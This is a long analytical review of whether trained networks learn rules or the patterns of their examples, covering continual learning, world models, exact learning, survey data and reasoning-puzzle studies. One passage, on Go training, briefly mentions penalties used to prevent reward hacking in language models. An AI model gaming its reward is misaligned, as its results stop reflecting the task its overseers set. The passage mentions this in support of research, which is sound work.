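The obvious remedy is to keep training the model on new experiences, but this leads to catastrophic forgetting, in which new lessons overwrite old ones. Suppose a network with two weights outputs 1 if an animal can fly and 0 if it can't. Its output is w₁ for an ordinary bird and w₁ + w₂ for a penguin. It has learned that birds fly, so w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 0, and it wrongly outputs 1 for the penguin. An ordinary training step might correct this by lowering both weights by 0.5. The output for the penguin is then 0, but the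 output for other birds has fallen to 0.5. Lowering w₁ by 0.02 and w₂ by 0.98 would also have corrected the penguin's output, while leaving other birds at 0.98.

Sutton and Javed want networks to learn a separate step size for every weight, so that a new example changes only the weights that need to change. They would also keep adding units with random weights. Ordinary training has random weights only at the start, and Sutton says it gradually uses up the variety they provide. Javed says existing language models could not simply switch to this method, because a network has to learn its step sizes along with its knowledge. Sutton hopes to have the combination working within a couple of years, so nobody can yet compare it with a language model of similar size.

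The interviewers, Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin, raised several good objections. Huang pointed out that assistants already adapt to their users through stored notes, and that the coding company Cursor uses data from its users' activity to update the weights of one of its models. Javed accepted Cursor's model as an example of continual learning, but an inefficient one, because it pools data from thousands of users and no user can teach it something of their own. Lin argued that people absorb ten thousand years of knowledge at school much faster than they could through experience. Sutton and Javed agreed that culture matters, and Javed had no objection to any amount of pretraining as long as learning continues afterwards, so their disagreement with the laboratories is narrower than it first appears. Thomas's objection that a language model loses its discoveries is similar, but Sutton and Javed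 also propose a remedy.

Sutton also says that AI does well at Go and mathematics because people already know the rules, and that no system has learned a model of its world and then planned with it. The second claim is too strong, because EfficientZero learned models of Atari games and planned with them in 2021. Javed's version, that no system plans with abstractions it has discovered for itself, is easier to defend, though whether it holds depends on what counts as an abstraction.

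### Learned models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objects to the dependence on text. In February 2025, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he told the news agency AFP that "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models) would not produce human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in early 2026 to develop an alternative.

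LeCun often compares a language model with a four-year-old. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and its optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second, for a total of about 10¹⁴ bytes. That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, and the child has also learned how objects fall, roll and break. One reply, suggested by Rothschild's example of the stolen bicycle, is that nearly all the bytes in a video are irrelevant detail.

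LeCun agrees about the detail, and his design is meant to discard it. One network turns each stretch of video into a numerical summary, and another predicts the next summary from the current one. When the wind blows through a tree, the system does not have to predict the movement of every leaf, because the summary can leave the leaves out. If the prediction also takes an action into account, the system can plan by predicting where various sequences of actions would lead and choosing the one that ends closest to its goal.

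In June 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a system of this kind, trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then control robot arms in laboratories it had never seen, and Meta reported that it succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up and place unfamiliar objects. The result shows that such a system can plan in the physical world after very little training on robot data, but moving objects is still far from general reasoning.

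LeCun has also argued that producing text one token at a time is unreliable in principle. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 0.1%, this is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.015% for 8,800. But DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 8,800 tokens on competition problems and still solved most of them. The formula assumes that a model cannot recover from a mistake, though language models trained by reward often go back and correct themselves.

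According to the theorem by Richens and colleagues, an agent that succeeds at enough long goals must contain a model of its world, however it was trained. This suggests a more general reply to LeCun, that the need for such a model is no reason to prefer his way of getting one. He would then have to argue that video and prediction lead there sooner, which is also uncertain. A report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025), argues that an agent cannot learn how to act by passively watching video or reading text. V-JEPA 2 needed its 62 hours of robot recordings for this reason.

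### Reward from the beginning

Text mostly records the results of people's thinking and omits the steps. A network that sees "2 × 5 = 10" may learn only which symbols go together, whereas "2 × 5 = 5 + 5 = 10" shows a way to get the answer. Han and colleagues at MIT and Harvard therefore think that training begins the wrong way. They suspect that predicting text gives a language model habits that later reinforcement learning cannot undo.

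They set simple tasks in two obscure programming languages to separate reasoning from remembered code. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which work on a row of memory cells. A program can print "hi" by raising a cell to 104, the code for "h", printing it, adding one and printing again. A Befunge program fills a grid, and the computer can read it in any direction. Each prompt included all the rules of the language and example programs. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved, with ten examples in the prompt for the printing tasks.

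| Model | Brainfuck: print two letters | Brainfuck: sort five items | Brainfuck: copy five characters | Befunge: print two letters | Befunge: Fibonacci numbers | Befunge: factorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 2 | 0 | 9 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
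| o1 | 65 | 1 | 95 | 93 | 0 | 0 |

The same tasks are easy for language models in Python. In Befunge, most of the models could print a word after seeing ten programs that did something similar, but they almost never wrote a program that calculated anything. This fits the suspicion that they were adapting examples. The scores for o1 are harder to reconcile with the argument. It did far better than the others in Brainfuck, though it too had learned to predict text before its training by reward, so the usual order of training did not prevent a large improvement. All six models date from 2024, and most programmers would also struggle to sort a list in Brainfuck.

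Han and colleagues also compared the two orders of training using Go on a small 9 × 9 board. One program learned only by reward. Others first imitated games by the top 100 players and then trained by reward, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitated play. The reward-only program won 66% of its games against a rival trained with a mild penalty and 92% against one trained with a stricter penalty. Han and colleagues expect both kinds of program to end up equally good if there is no penalty and training is unlimited.

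They could not train a language model from scratch, so they tested a milder version of the idea on a small pretrained one. The model had to pick out the vector at right angles to a given vector. For (−2, −1, 0) the answer might be (0, 0, 2), because multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives zero. The model started at 89% on test problems, and training by reward raised this to 93%. When it was trained first on questions paired with bare answers and then by reward, it scored 100% on the training problems but fell to 80% on the test. It had learned to answer immediately, so it wrote no steps for the reward to improve.

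The experiment is good evidence against training on bare answers but weaker evidence against pretraining, because the winning model had also been pretrained. The Go result depends on the penalty. Han and colleagues consider the penalty necessary to prevent reward hacking in language models, but some training with automatic checkers omits it.

Starting from nothing also has a practical problem. A vocabulary of 40,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶ sequences of ten tokens, so an untrained network would almost never write a correct answer and would have nothing to learn from. Han and colleagues propose starting with artificial games that use few symbols, since ten symbols allow only 10¹⁰ such sequences. Engineers would then keep the middle of the network and replace the parts that read and write symbols, so it could learn language. They would also store facts in a separate memory and let the network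 consult only a little of it at a time. Nobody knows which games would teach reasoning that carries over to language, and Han and colleagues accept that badly chosen ones would not.

### Right on average and right every time

György and colleagues, four researchers at Google DeepMind, object to the target. Let the loss ℓ(x, θ) be 1 if a network with weights θ gives a wrong answer to the input x, and 0 if it gives a right one. Statistical learning tries to make the average loss small over inputs drawn from some distribution μ:

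L_μ(θ) = E[ℓ(x, θ)]

Exact learning, an idea that the computer scientist Dana Angluin introduced in the 1980s, looks at the worst case over all possible inputs:

L\*(θ) = max ℓ(x, θ)

One wrong answer anywhere makes L\* equal to 1. Making it 0 means performing perfectly on every distribution, including those that differ from the training distribution.

A network can do very well by the first measure and fail completely by the second. Suppose it has to learn whether one whole number from 0 to 127 is at least as large as another. There are 128 × 128 = 16,384 pairs, and the two numbers are equal in 128 of them. A network that learns "larger than" instead gets only those 128 pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 99.2% even though it has learned a different rule.

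Random pairs might not reveal this in testing or correct it in training. There is a 46% chance that 100 random pairs include no equal ones. For numbers of up to 32 binary digits, only one random pair in 4.3 billion is equal, so a network with the wrong rule would be right more than 99.9999999% of the time. György and colleagues prove that no learner can reliably tell two such rules apart unless it sees enough random examples to have a fair chance of including a case where they differ. A learner could have a built-in preference for the correct rule, but a system that has to handle ordinary language cannot have many such preferences.

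György and colleagues favour teaching as the remedy. For one simple kind of learner, they prove that at most 30 well-chosen pairs are enough to determine the rule for numbers up to 127. A teacher can also show the steps. The researchers trained a small transformer on logic puzzles such as "If frail then grumpy. Frail. Grumpy?", with every deduction written out. It solved all the new puzzles generated in the same way as the training puzzles, and 99.9% of those generated in another way. Without the steps, it did much worse on the second kind. The researchers regard even the 99.9% result as falling just short of success.

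Exactness is also hard to confirm, because it might require testing every input, and there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of 32-digit binary numbers. Even if a program that cannot make logical errors does the deduction, a learned component still has to translate the question into formal language, and it can get the translation wrong. György and colleagues cite a system that correctly translated 76% of problems like those it had trained on and 46% of others.

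People do not meet this standard either. They make mistakes in long additions and forget the exceptions to rules, yet they are the usual example of general intelligence. AAAI itself notes that people find reasoning with guarantees difficult. If AGI means being able to do what people can do, exact learning cannot be essential for it, contrary to the title of György and colleagues' paper.

Part of their argument still holds despite this objection. Someone who knows what "at least as large as" means may slip, but will usually accept a correction and can state the rule. The network's error in the example is not a slip, and asking it to check its work would not help. So the kind of error matters more than the number. György and colleagues also have a practical reason for wanting exactness, since even a rare mistake is unacceptable if it could cause a catastrophe.

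### What researchers expect

The most quoted survey on this subject is part of the AAAI report of March 2025. Of its 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Its main result was that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*).

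The 76% figure is hard to interpret. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% is probably a share of fewer than 475 people. News reports also made the question more specific. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* describes it as being about adding computing power and data, and the headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrows it to language models. The biggest uncertainty is what respondents took "current approaches" to mean. AAAI prepared the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, as laboratories were adopting reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Respondents could have regarded that method as more scaling or as the new idea that scaling lacked.

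Other answers show more clearly what the respondents thought was missing. When asked how much of a system with human-level reasoning would have to consist of symbolic techniques, such as logic and explicit rules, 61.8% said at least half. But only 37.4% of those who answered the questions on reasoning agreed with György and colleagues that a process needs guaranteed correctness to count as reasoning.

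No comparable survey seems to have repeated the question about scaling. Later surveys are mostly about when AGI will arrive, which is a different question because someone can expect AGI soon from a method that does not exist yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a 2022 survey, AI researchers' median estimate gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. A year later, the date was 2047. The review warns that the answers depend heavily on question wording and that optimists may be more likely to take part.

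*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. In 2025 a quarter of these experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%. These are famous, precisely stated mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The experts therefore disagreed widely even about the kind of task on which training had done best.

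Another of the panel's results shows how easily such figures can be misstated. The institute first presented 23% as the chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, but the experts had been guessing what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025). In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) revisited, for the first time, a long-term question from the panel's first round. It too dealt with dates and effects but did not address which kind of training would produce the progress.

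### Who has changed their mind

Few prominent researchers have publicly switched sides since 2024, but several have partly changed their views. In December 2024, François Chollet called OpenAI's o3 a real advance because of its score on a reasoning test he had designed, on which language models had long done badly. Even Marcus, a critic of neural networks for decades, conceded that OpenAI's mathematical system might be a step towards AGI.

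Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and had been a leading believer in scaling, moved the other way. In November 2025 he said that the age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research. He cited as evidence that language models did much better on tests than in everyday work and generalised far worse than people. The mathematical results of 2026 came later, and they are better evidence that models can solve difficult problems than that they can do everyday work well.

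Sutton and LeCun have not changed their views. Sutton says he has always held his present view and that the rest of the field has become strange. György and colleagues explain why new results persuade some critics so little. Newer models often fix published failures, but people have then always found new failures of the same kind. This fairly describes the years up to 2025. This pattern also makes the criticism hard to refute, because no number of fixes can rule out another failure.

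### Who stands to gain

The leaders of AI companies have an obvious interest in saying that AGI is near. Early in 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that systems pointing towards it were "coming into view", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said it could arrive as early as 2026. Fortune noted that such predictions help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. O'Donovan and colleagues recommend scepticism towards anyone with a financial or political stake in the technology they are assessing. They add that the people closest to a technology are usually more uncertain about it than those one step removed.

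The same caution applies to many of the critics. Sutton, LeCun and Sutskever all run companies that need investors to believe in a different method. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, published Sutton's interview, in which he mentioned that he had talked to his hosts that day about investing. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI panel, works at IBM. She argues in IBM's *Beyond big models* for "integrating different approaches, not just making models bigger", and the company presents structured reasoning as something it can offer.

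Universities have an interest too. AAAI says that the leading models are too large and expensive for universities to build, so academics have more to contribute if progress depends on new ideas. Three specialists in automated reasoning and planning led the work on its reasoning chapter, which also recommends doing more to publicise the successes of formal methods. The 76% may still be right, but it came from a group with reasons to hope for that answer.

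György and colleagues are harder to classify because their employer, Google DeepMind, sells language models built with the methods they criticise but also built AlphaProof, which combines learning with a formal proof checker. A change of direction could benefit the company or embarrass it. Their theorem about random examples would hold in either case, but it does not settle whether general intelligence requires exactness.

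## Do trained systems learn rules or the patterns of their examples?

The evidence limit would matter much less if a network could learn from examples how to apply whatever rule someone gives it. It could then use a by-law or an instruction as evidence, as a person does. But the network might instead learn which answers tend to go with which kinds of problem. This works equally well on problems that resemble the training problems, so ordinary tests cannot show which it has learned. Several research groups have therefore looked for problems on which the two would give different results.

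### Rules written in English

McCarthy's Advice Taker was meant to reason from facts and rules in a formal language. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, tried the same thing with English sentences. In one of their problems, Bob is big, big people are rough and all rough people are green. Working out whether Bob is green takes two steps. They trained RoBERTa, a transformer that had already learned to fill in missing words, to answer "true" or "false" without writing out the steps.

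After training on problems of up to three steps, the network got 98.8% of four-step problems right and 97.6% of five-step ones. It looked as if it had learned the rules of deduction, because it had never seen problems that long. A network trained on problems of up to two steps got 71% of three-step problems right and only 37% of five-step ones, which is worse than guessing, presumably because it treated any conclusion it couldn't reach as false. Clark and colleagues claimed only that their network reproduced the answers of a formal reasoner, and left open whether it was reasoning. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) later pointed out that the problems were relatively simple.

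### A network that could have learned the right method

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, gave BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa, a harder test. Their problems describe a person named Alice using 5 to 30 adjectives. Each gives some facts ("Alice is kind") and some rules ("if calm and tall, then proud"), and the network must decide whether another adjective follows. The wording is always the same and the meanings of the adjectives don't matter, so solving the problems takes only logic.

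A simple method solves all of these problems. It goes through the rules, adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are already established, and repeats until nothing new appears. Suppose Alice is kind and the rules are "if kind, then calm" and "if calm and tall, then proud". The first round adds "calm". The method then stops because nothing shows that Alice is tall, so the answer to "Is Alice proud?" is "false".

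Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT can carry out this method by working out suitable weights. The first layer reads the problem, and each later layer performs one round. A network with n layers can solve problems that need up to n − 2 rounds, so the standard 12-layer version can handle ten. The test problems needed at most six, and the network with these weights solved all of them. The right method is therefore in BERT's hypothesis class, so the model-choice limit cannot explain a failure to learn it.

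The researchers generated training problems in two ways. In "rules first", a program draws facts and rules at random and then works out which adjectives follow. In "answers first", it decides at random which adjectives will be true and then draws facts and rules consistent with those choices. Either method can produce every possible problem. Sampling uniformly from all possible problems would have been a poor choice because more than 99.99% of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. The table shows the percentage of answers that BERT got right after training on problems from each method.

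| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Random guessing would score about 50%. The correct method is the same for both kinds of problem, so a network that had learned it would have done well on both. Training on a mixture of the two kinds raised both scores. But the network then answered only 55% of six-step problems correctly in a third set, which differed from "answers first" mainly in allowing more alternative proofs.

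### Why the shortcuts are hard to remove

BERT had learned to use clues such as the number of rules. Adding a rule can add conclusions but never remove them, so problems with more rules more often have the answer "true". The answer was "true" for 93% of the rules-first problems with 80 rules. A network can therefore do well by counting the rules without applying them. How well the clue works depends on how the problems were made, which is why the scores fell when the source of the problems changed.

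To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues made a new training set in which "true" and "false" were equally common for every number of rules up to 80. A network trained on this set got 68% of the six-step answers-first problems right, up from 57%. Removing this one clue helped, but the researchers had to generate ten times as many problems as they kept.

Removing several clues at once requires generating far more problems. If a share p of the problems with some feature have the answer "true", balancing the answers means discarding most of the true ones, so the program has to generate about 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many problems as it will use. Of the rules-first problems with 15 facts, 91% are true, which requires about 5.5 times as many. The share rises to 97.5% among those whose rules also have a certain average length, which requires 20 times as many, and to 99.1% among those that also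 have exactly 58 rules, which requires 56 times as many. Nobody can list all such features, and some are probably too complicated for a person to think of.

This is good evidence that a network trained on answers can fail to learn a rule it is able to represent. But BERT had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. György and colleagues' small transformer, which wrote out every deduction, did much better on puzzles from a different source. The BERT result therefore applies less directly to language models that write out their steps.

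### Four puzzles from Apple

In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested whether language models use shortcuts to solve school mathematics problems. Their test, GSM-Symbolic, turned word problems into templates and changed the names and numbers, which usually lowered accuracy. Adding irrelevant remarks lowered it further. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are small. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Language models have since solved research problems that had no known answer, which can't be done by filling in remembered templates.

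The next study from the group caused a bigger argument. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose puzzles that they could make harder by adding one object at a time, while the rules stayed the same:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. There is one spare peg.
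- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line with one empty space have to change sides by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all leading systems in early 2025. They had to write out every move, and a program checked each one.

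| Puzzle | Size N | Shortest solution | Where accuracy fell to about zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks | 2ᴺ − 1 moves | Mostly by 8 or 9 disks |
| Checker Jumping | Checkers of each colour | (N + 1)² − 1 moves | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Pairs of actor and agent | 11 crossings for 3 pairs | About 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Blocks | Grows in proportion to N | Varied; 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

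On small puzzles, ordinary language models did at least as well as versions trained to reason. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both failed completely on large ones. The reasoning models' chains of thought became shorter as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, although they had plenty of room to continue. Putting a step-by-step solution method in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made almost no difference. This matters for the evidence limit because exact instructions are about the most useful information a solver could get.

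Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalizes. Gary Marcus saw the paper as close to a knockout blow for language models. Simple programs solve the eight-disk puzzle every time, and he thought a system that could not do the same did not qualify as AGI.

### Which of the objections hold

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, argued that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows solutions for up to about 12 disks. This was correct for the largest puzzles, and the Apple group dropped those with more than 12 disks. But a solution for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen suggested that the models gave up early, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". That would explain missing moves but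 not wrong ones, and on eight-disk puzzles the first wrong move came after about 40 moves.

Accumulated error, the basis of LeCun's argument about long answers, is a better explanation, because a small, constant error rate can look like a sudden collapse as puzzles get longer. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, apply LeCun's formula to moves. A solver that gets 99% of moves right solves 73% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of seven-disk puzzles, 8% of eight-disk puzzles and practically no ten-disk ones.

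The Apple group replied that the collapse remained when DeepSeek-R1 always chose its most probable token. This rules out errors from random sampling, but a network's most probable token can still be wrong. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks' labels shuffled so that a memorized solution would be useless. As the number of moves increased, accuracy fell along the curve expected from accumulating errors, which suggests that the models were following the rule but making occasional mistakes. This explanation fits less well with Apple's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten. With a constant error rate, the first mistake would come at about the same point in both. Perhaps extra disks make each move harder to get right.

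Lawsen also found that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat that holds three cannot get six or more pairs across. The Apple group had counted these puzzles as failures. Lawsen was right, and the group removed them. But the models had already failed with three pairs, for which a solution exists. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) counts 2²ⁿ⁺¹ arrangements of n pairs and a boat, or 128 for three pairs, and many of those break the rules. A solver that got 99% of crossings right would complete all 11 crossings in the three-pair solution about 90% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually went wrong after about four.

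River Crossing is the best evidence in *The Illusion of Thinking* that the models relied on familiar patterns. The Apple group suspected that larger versions of the puzzle were rare on the web. An informal replication found that Claude models did better with three pairs when the prompt used one of the puzzle's traditional names, such as "missionaries and cannibals". The puzzle is also harder than the length of its solution suggests, because the solver has to search for each crossing, whereas a fixed recipe gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) lists both the number of possible moves and the growth in solution length among the properties that limit how well a network can learn a puzzle.

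Another objection was that the models had no tools. Lawsen asked several of them to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they nearly always wrote a correct one. The Apple group answered that such programs are probably in the training text, so writing one shows little about reasoning. They compared the objection to a student's complaint about having to do integrals by hand in an exam.

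Their answer is convincing for the Tower of Hanoi, but less so for a River Crossing test by Khan and colleagues. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed with five pairs and sometimes wrongly answered that the puzzle was impossible. With a programming tool, it solved the puzzle for 20 pairs and a boat for four. Its first method failed when it ran a simulation, so it switched to one that keeps each actor with their agent. Two pairs row over and one pair rows back, so each round trip leaves one more pair on the far side. This takes 37 crossings for 20 pairs, and the same method works for any number of pairs. GPT-4o, which had not been trained to reason this way, also had the tool but accepted a faulty method. This was a single demonstration, but it shows a model testing its rule, finding it wrong and replacing it with a better one.

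Finally, the Apple group did not test any people. Few people could write out 255 moves without a mistake, so most would fail Marcus's standard for general intelligence. The lack of a human comparison undermines conclusions about AGI, but not the narrower finding that the models of early 2025 could not reliably follow a written method for a few hundred steps.

### Long calculations in 2026

A more recent puzzle suggests that language models still have this weakness, though it now appears in longer calculations. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) uses a hidden list of terms. Each term names three of 12 switches and is true when all three are on. Each row of data gives the switch positions, which terms count, and a label that is 1 if an odd number of those terms are true and 0 otherwise. The solver sees the beginning of the list and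 32 rows, and has to name the next term.

Suppose the only known term names switches 2, 5 and 9. In a row where all three are on and both this term and the unknown one count toward the label, the known term is true. If the label is 0, the number of true terms is even, so the unknown term must also be true and its switches must all be on. If the label is 1, the unknown term is false. With enough rows, only one of the 220 possible terms is left.

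The designers wanted to rule out shortcuts like BERT's. They chose the terms at random, so the known ones give no hint about the next. As the list gets longer, the labels also look more like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't work through the known terms. The table shows how often OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 named the next term correctly.

| Known terms | Sol 5.6 alone | Opus 4.8 alone | Sol 5.6 running code | Opus 4.8 running code |
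|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Accumulated error could explain this collapse too. Each row involves about half of the known terms, so the solver has to check about 240 terms when 15 are known, 2,000 when 127 are known and 4,100 when 255 are known. If it got one check in 600 wrong and any mistake made the answer wrong, it would succeed 67%, 3% and 0.1% of the time, which is close to the success rates seen across the two models.

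Koplow and colleagues also let two small models write and run a successful program, then stopped them from running code. The program was still in view, but the models' accuracy on the next term fell to about chance because they couldn't carry out the steps themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may manage longer calculations without running code, though a model that can run code has less need to do so.

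### Letters that change places

Nobody outside the laboratories knows exactly what a leading language model was trained on, so it is hard to tell whether a test problem is new to it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this difficulty by training networks from scratch on strings of letters, using two operations. "Rotate" moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each example shows two operations applied in a row, including the string produced by the first.

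The networks made no errors on combinations they had been trained on. In one experiment, the training data included every combination except "shift, shift", so the networks had seen "shift" as both a first and a second step. When tested on "shift, shift", they always produced the correct intermediate string but got only 0.01% of the final answers right. They did just as badly on "rotate, rotate" when that was the missing combination, even though rotating twice gives back the original string.

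Other networks practised only "rotate, shift" and then had to do "shift, rotate". They got all the final answers right, even though all their written steps were wrong. Both orders give the same result, so the networks could use the order they knew and still arrive at the right string. Networks trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chains of thought reproduce patterns from training and become unreliable even when problems change moderately. They support this with a theorem, which in outline states that

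R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows

R is the average loss and B is the largest possible loss. Δ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the test problems differ from the training problems. The theorem only limits how badly a network can do. If the test contains nothing that could have occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss. A network that had learned the rule perfectly would also satisfy this limit, so the case depends on the experiments.

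Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, replied that a network with about 600,000 adjustable numbers was too small to show anything about large language models. The revised study answers part of this objection. It found similar trends in networks with up to 3 billion adjustable numbers and in two existing language models, with 8 and 14 billion, that the researchers trained further on letter problems. Goedecke also objected that the task is computation rather than reasoning, since the network never has to choose between approaches or turn back. That is correct if reasoning is search, as Nwadike and colleagues define it. But a reasoner must still be able to use a familiar operation in a new combination, and these networks could not.

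### Syllogisms

In *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*, Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026) go further and argue that no amount of training data is enough. They study syllogisms, in which two statements about three groups lead to a third statement. For example, if some lawyers are presidents and no presidents are scientists, then some lawyers are not scientists. Syllogisms come in 256 forms, of which 24 are valid.

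They tested GPT-5 on all 256 forms in four versions, which named the groups with ordinary words, doubled words, single letters or long random strings. It judged 98% to 100% of them correctly. A system that always gave the more common answer would score 91%, because that answer is right for 232 of the forms. With random strings, GPT-5 judged every form correctly, but 25 of its explanations were wrong. Dong and colleagues require both the judgement and the explanation to be right on any input, which is close to the exactness that György and colleagues require.

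One of their arguments concerns how language models choose words. In the sentence "All A are B, all B are C, therefore ... A are C", both "all" and "some" would be correct in the gap, but the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 100%, so a network cannot give 100% to both. The argument mistakenly equates the probability of writing a word with confidence that a statement is true. If asked about each conclusion separately, the network could give "yes" a probability near 100% both times.

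They also argue that learning to recognise things conflicts with learning to deduce. A good recogniser fills in whatever is missing from a picture, whereas deduction must not add anything to the premises. Their example is Euler Net, a network that reads syllogisms as pictures of coloured circles. After seeing two pictures that each contained a single green circle, it concluded that the blue circle contained the red one. It scored 99.8% on its original test but only 56% on circles of random size and position. Repeated training on its mistakes raised the second score to 97.8%.

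Euler Net's failure, like BERT's, shows that a high score on familiar problems can be misleading. It does not establish a limit for all trained systems. BERT with hand-set weights did exact logic on the kind of problem it was tested on, so transformers in general are capable of it. Dong and colleagues also say that training stops once every answer is right, which leaves wrong explanations uncorrected, but that is true only if the training checks only the answers.

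### From small networks to large ones

BERT, Euler Net and the letter networks are poor guides to how well a leading language model will score. BERT and Euler Net had to answer without writing any steps. The letter networks were trained on only two operations, which did little to teach them that operations can be combined freely, while a language model's training data contains thousands of operations in all sorts of combinations. When Zhao and colleagues added examples of a missing combination, the networks learned it quickly, though the new examples were only about 0.015% of the data. Size also matters. In Koplow and colleagues' puzzle, larger models failed later than small ones, but they still failed. Small models without tools had fallen to about chance by 31 known terms, while Sol 5.6 made no mistakes with 15 but failed with 127.

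Zhang and colleagues' point about shortcuts does carry over, because it concerns logic problems and not BERT. A conclusion is more likely to follow when a problem contains more rules, whichever network reads the problem, so any learner that gets credit only for its answers can gain from counting rules. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also usually checks only the final answer. Long answers and varied problems make most shortcuts less useful, since it is easier to guess "true" correctly than to guess a particular number or a working program, but they do not guarantee that a language model has learned the rule. In the obscure programming languages, o1 did far better than earlier models on some tasks and still failed on others, which suggests that a model can learn some rules properly and not others.

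### Telling a rule from a set of patterns

A good test of whether a system has learned rules is to change something that should make no difference to them. Someone who has learned the rules of the Tower of Hanoi can still use them when the labels on the disks change, and deduction works the same way no matter how a program generated the problems. GPT-5's scores on syllogisms barely changed with the wording, as one would expect if it had learned the rule. The Claude models' results on River Crossing depended on what the prompt called the puzzle, which suggests that they had learned the patterns of their examples.

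Long problems need a different approach, because accumulated error can hide a rule that the model has learned. *LEAD* (2026) describes a test in which the model is given only the current position and must produce one move and the resulting position. If it does this as well at move 500 as at move 5, its failures on whole puzzles come from accumulated error. If it does badly whenever the position is unusual, it has probably not learned the rule. The test also distinguishes choosing the wrong move from writing down the wrong result.

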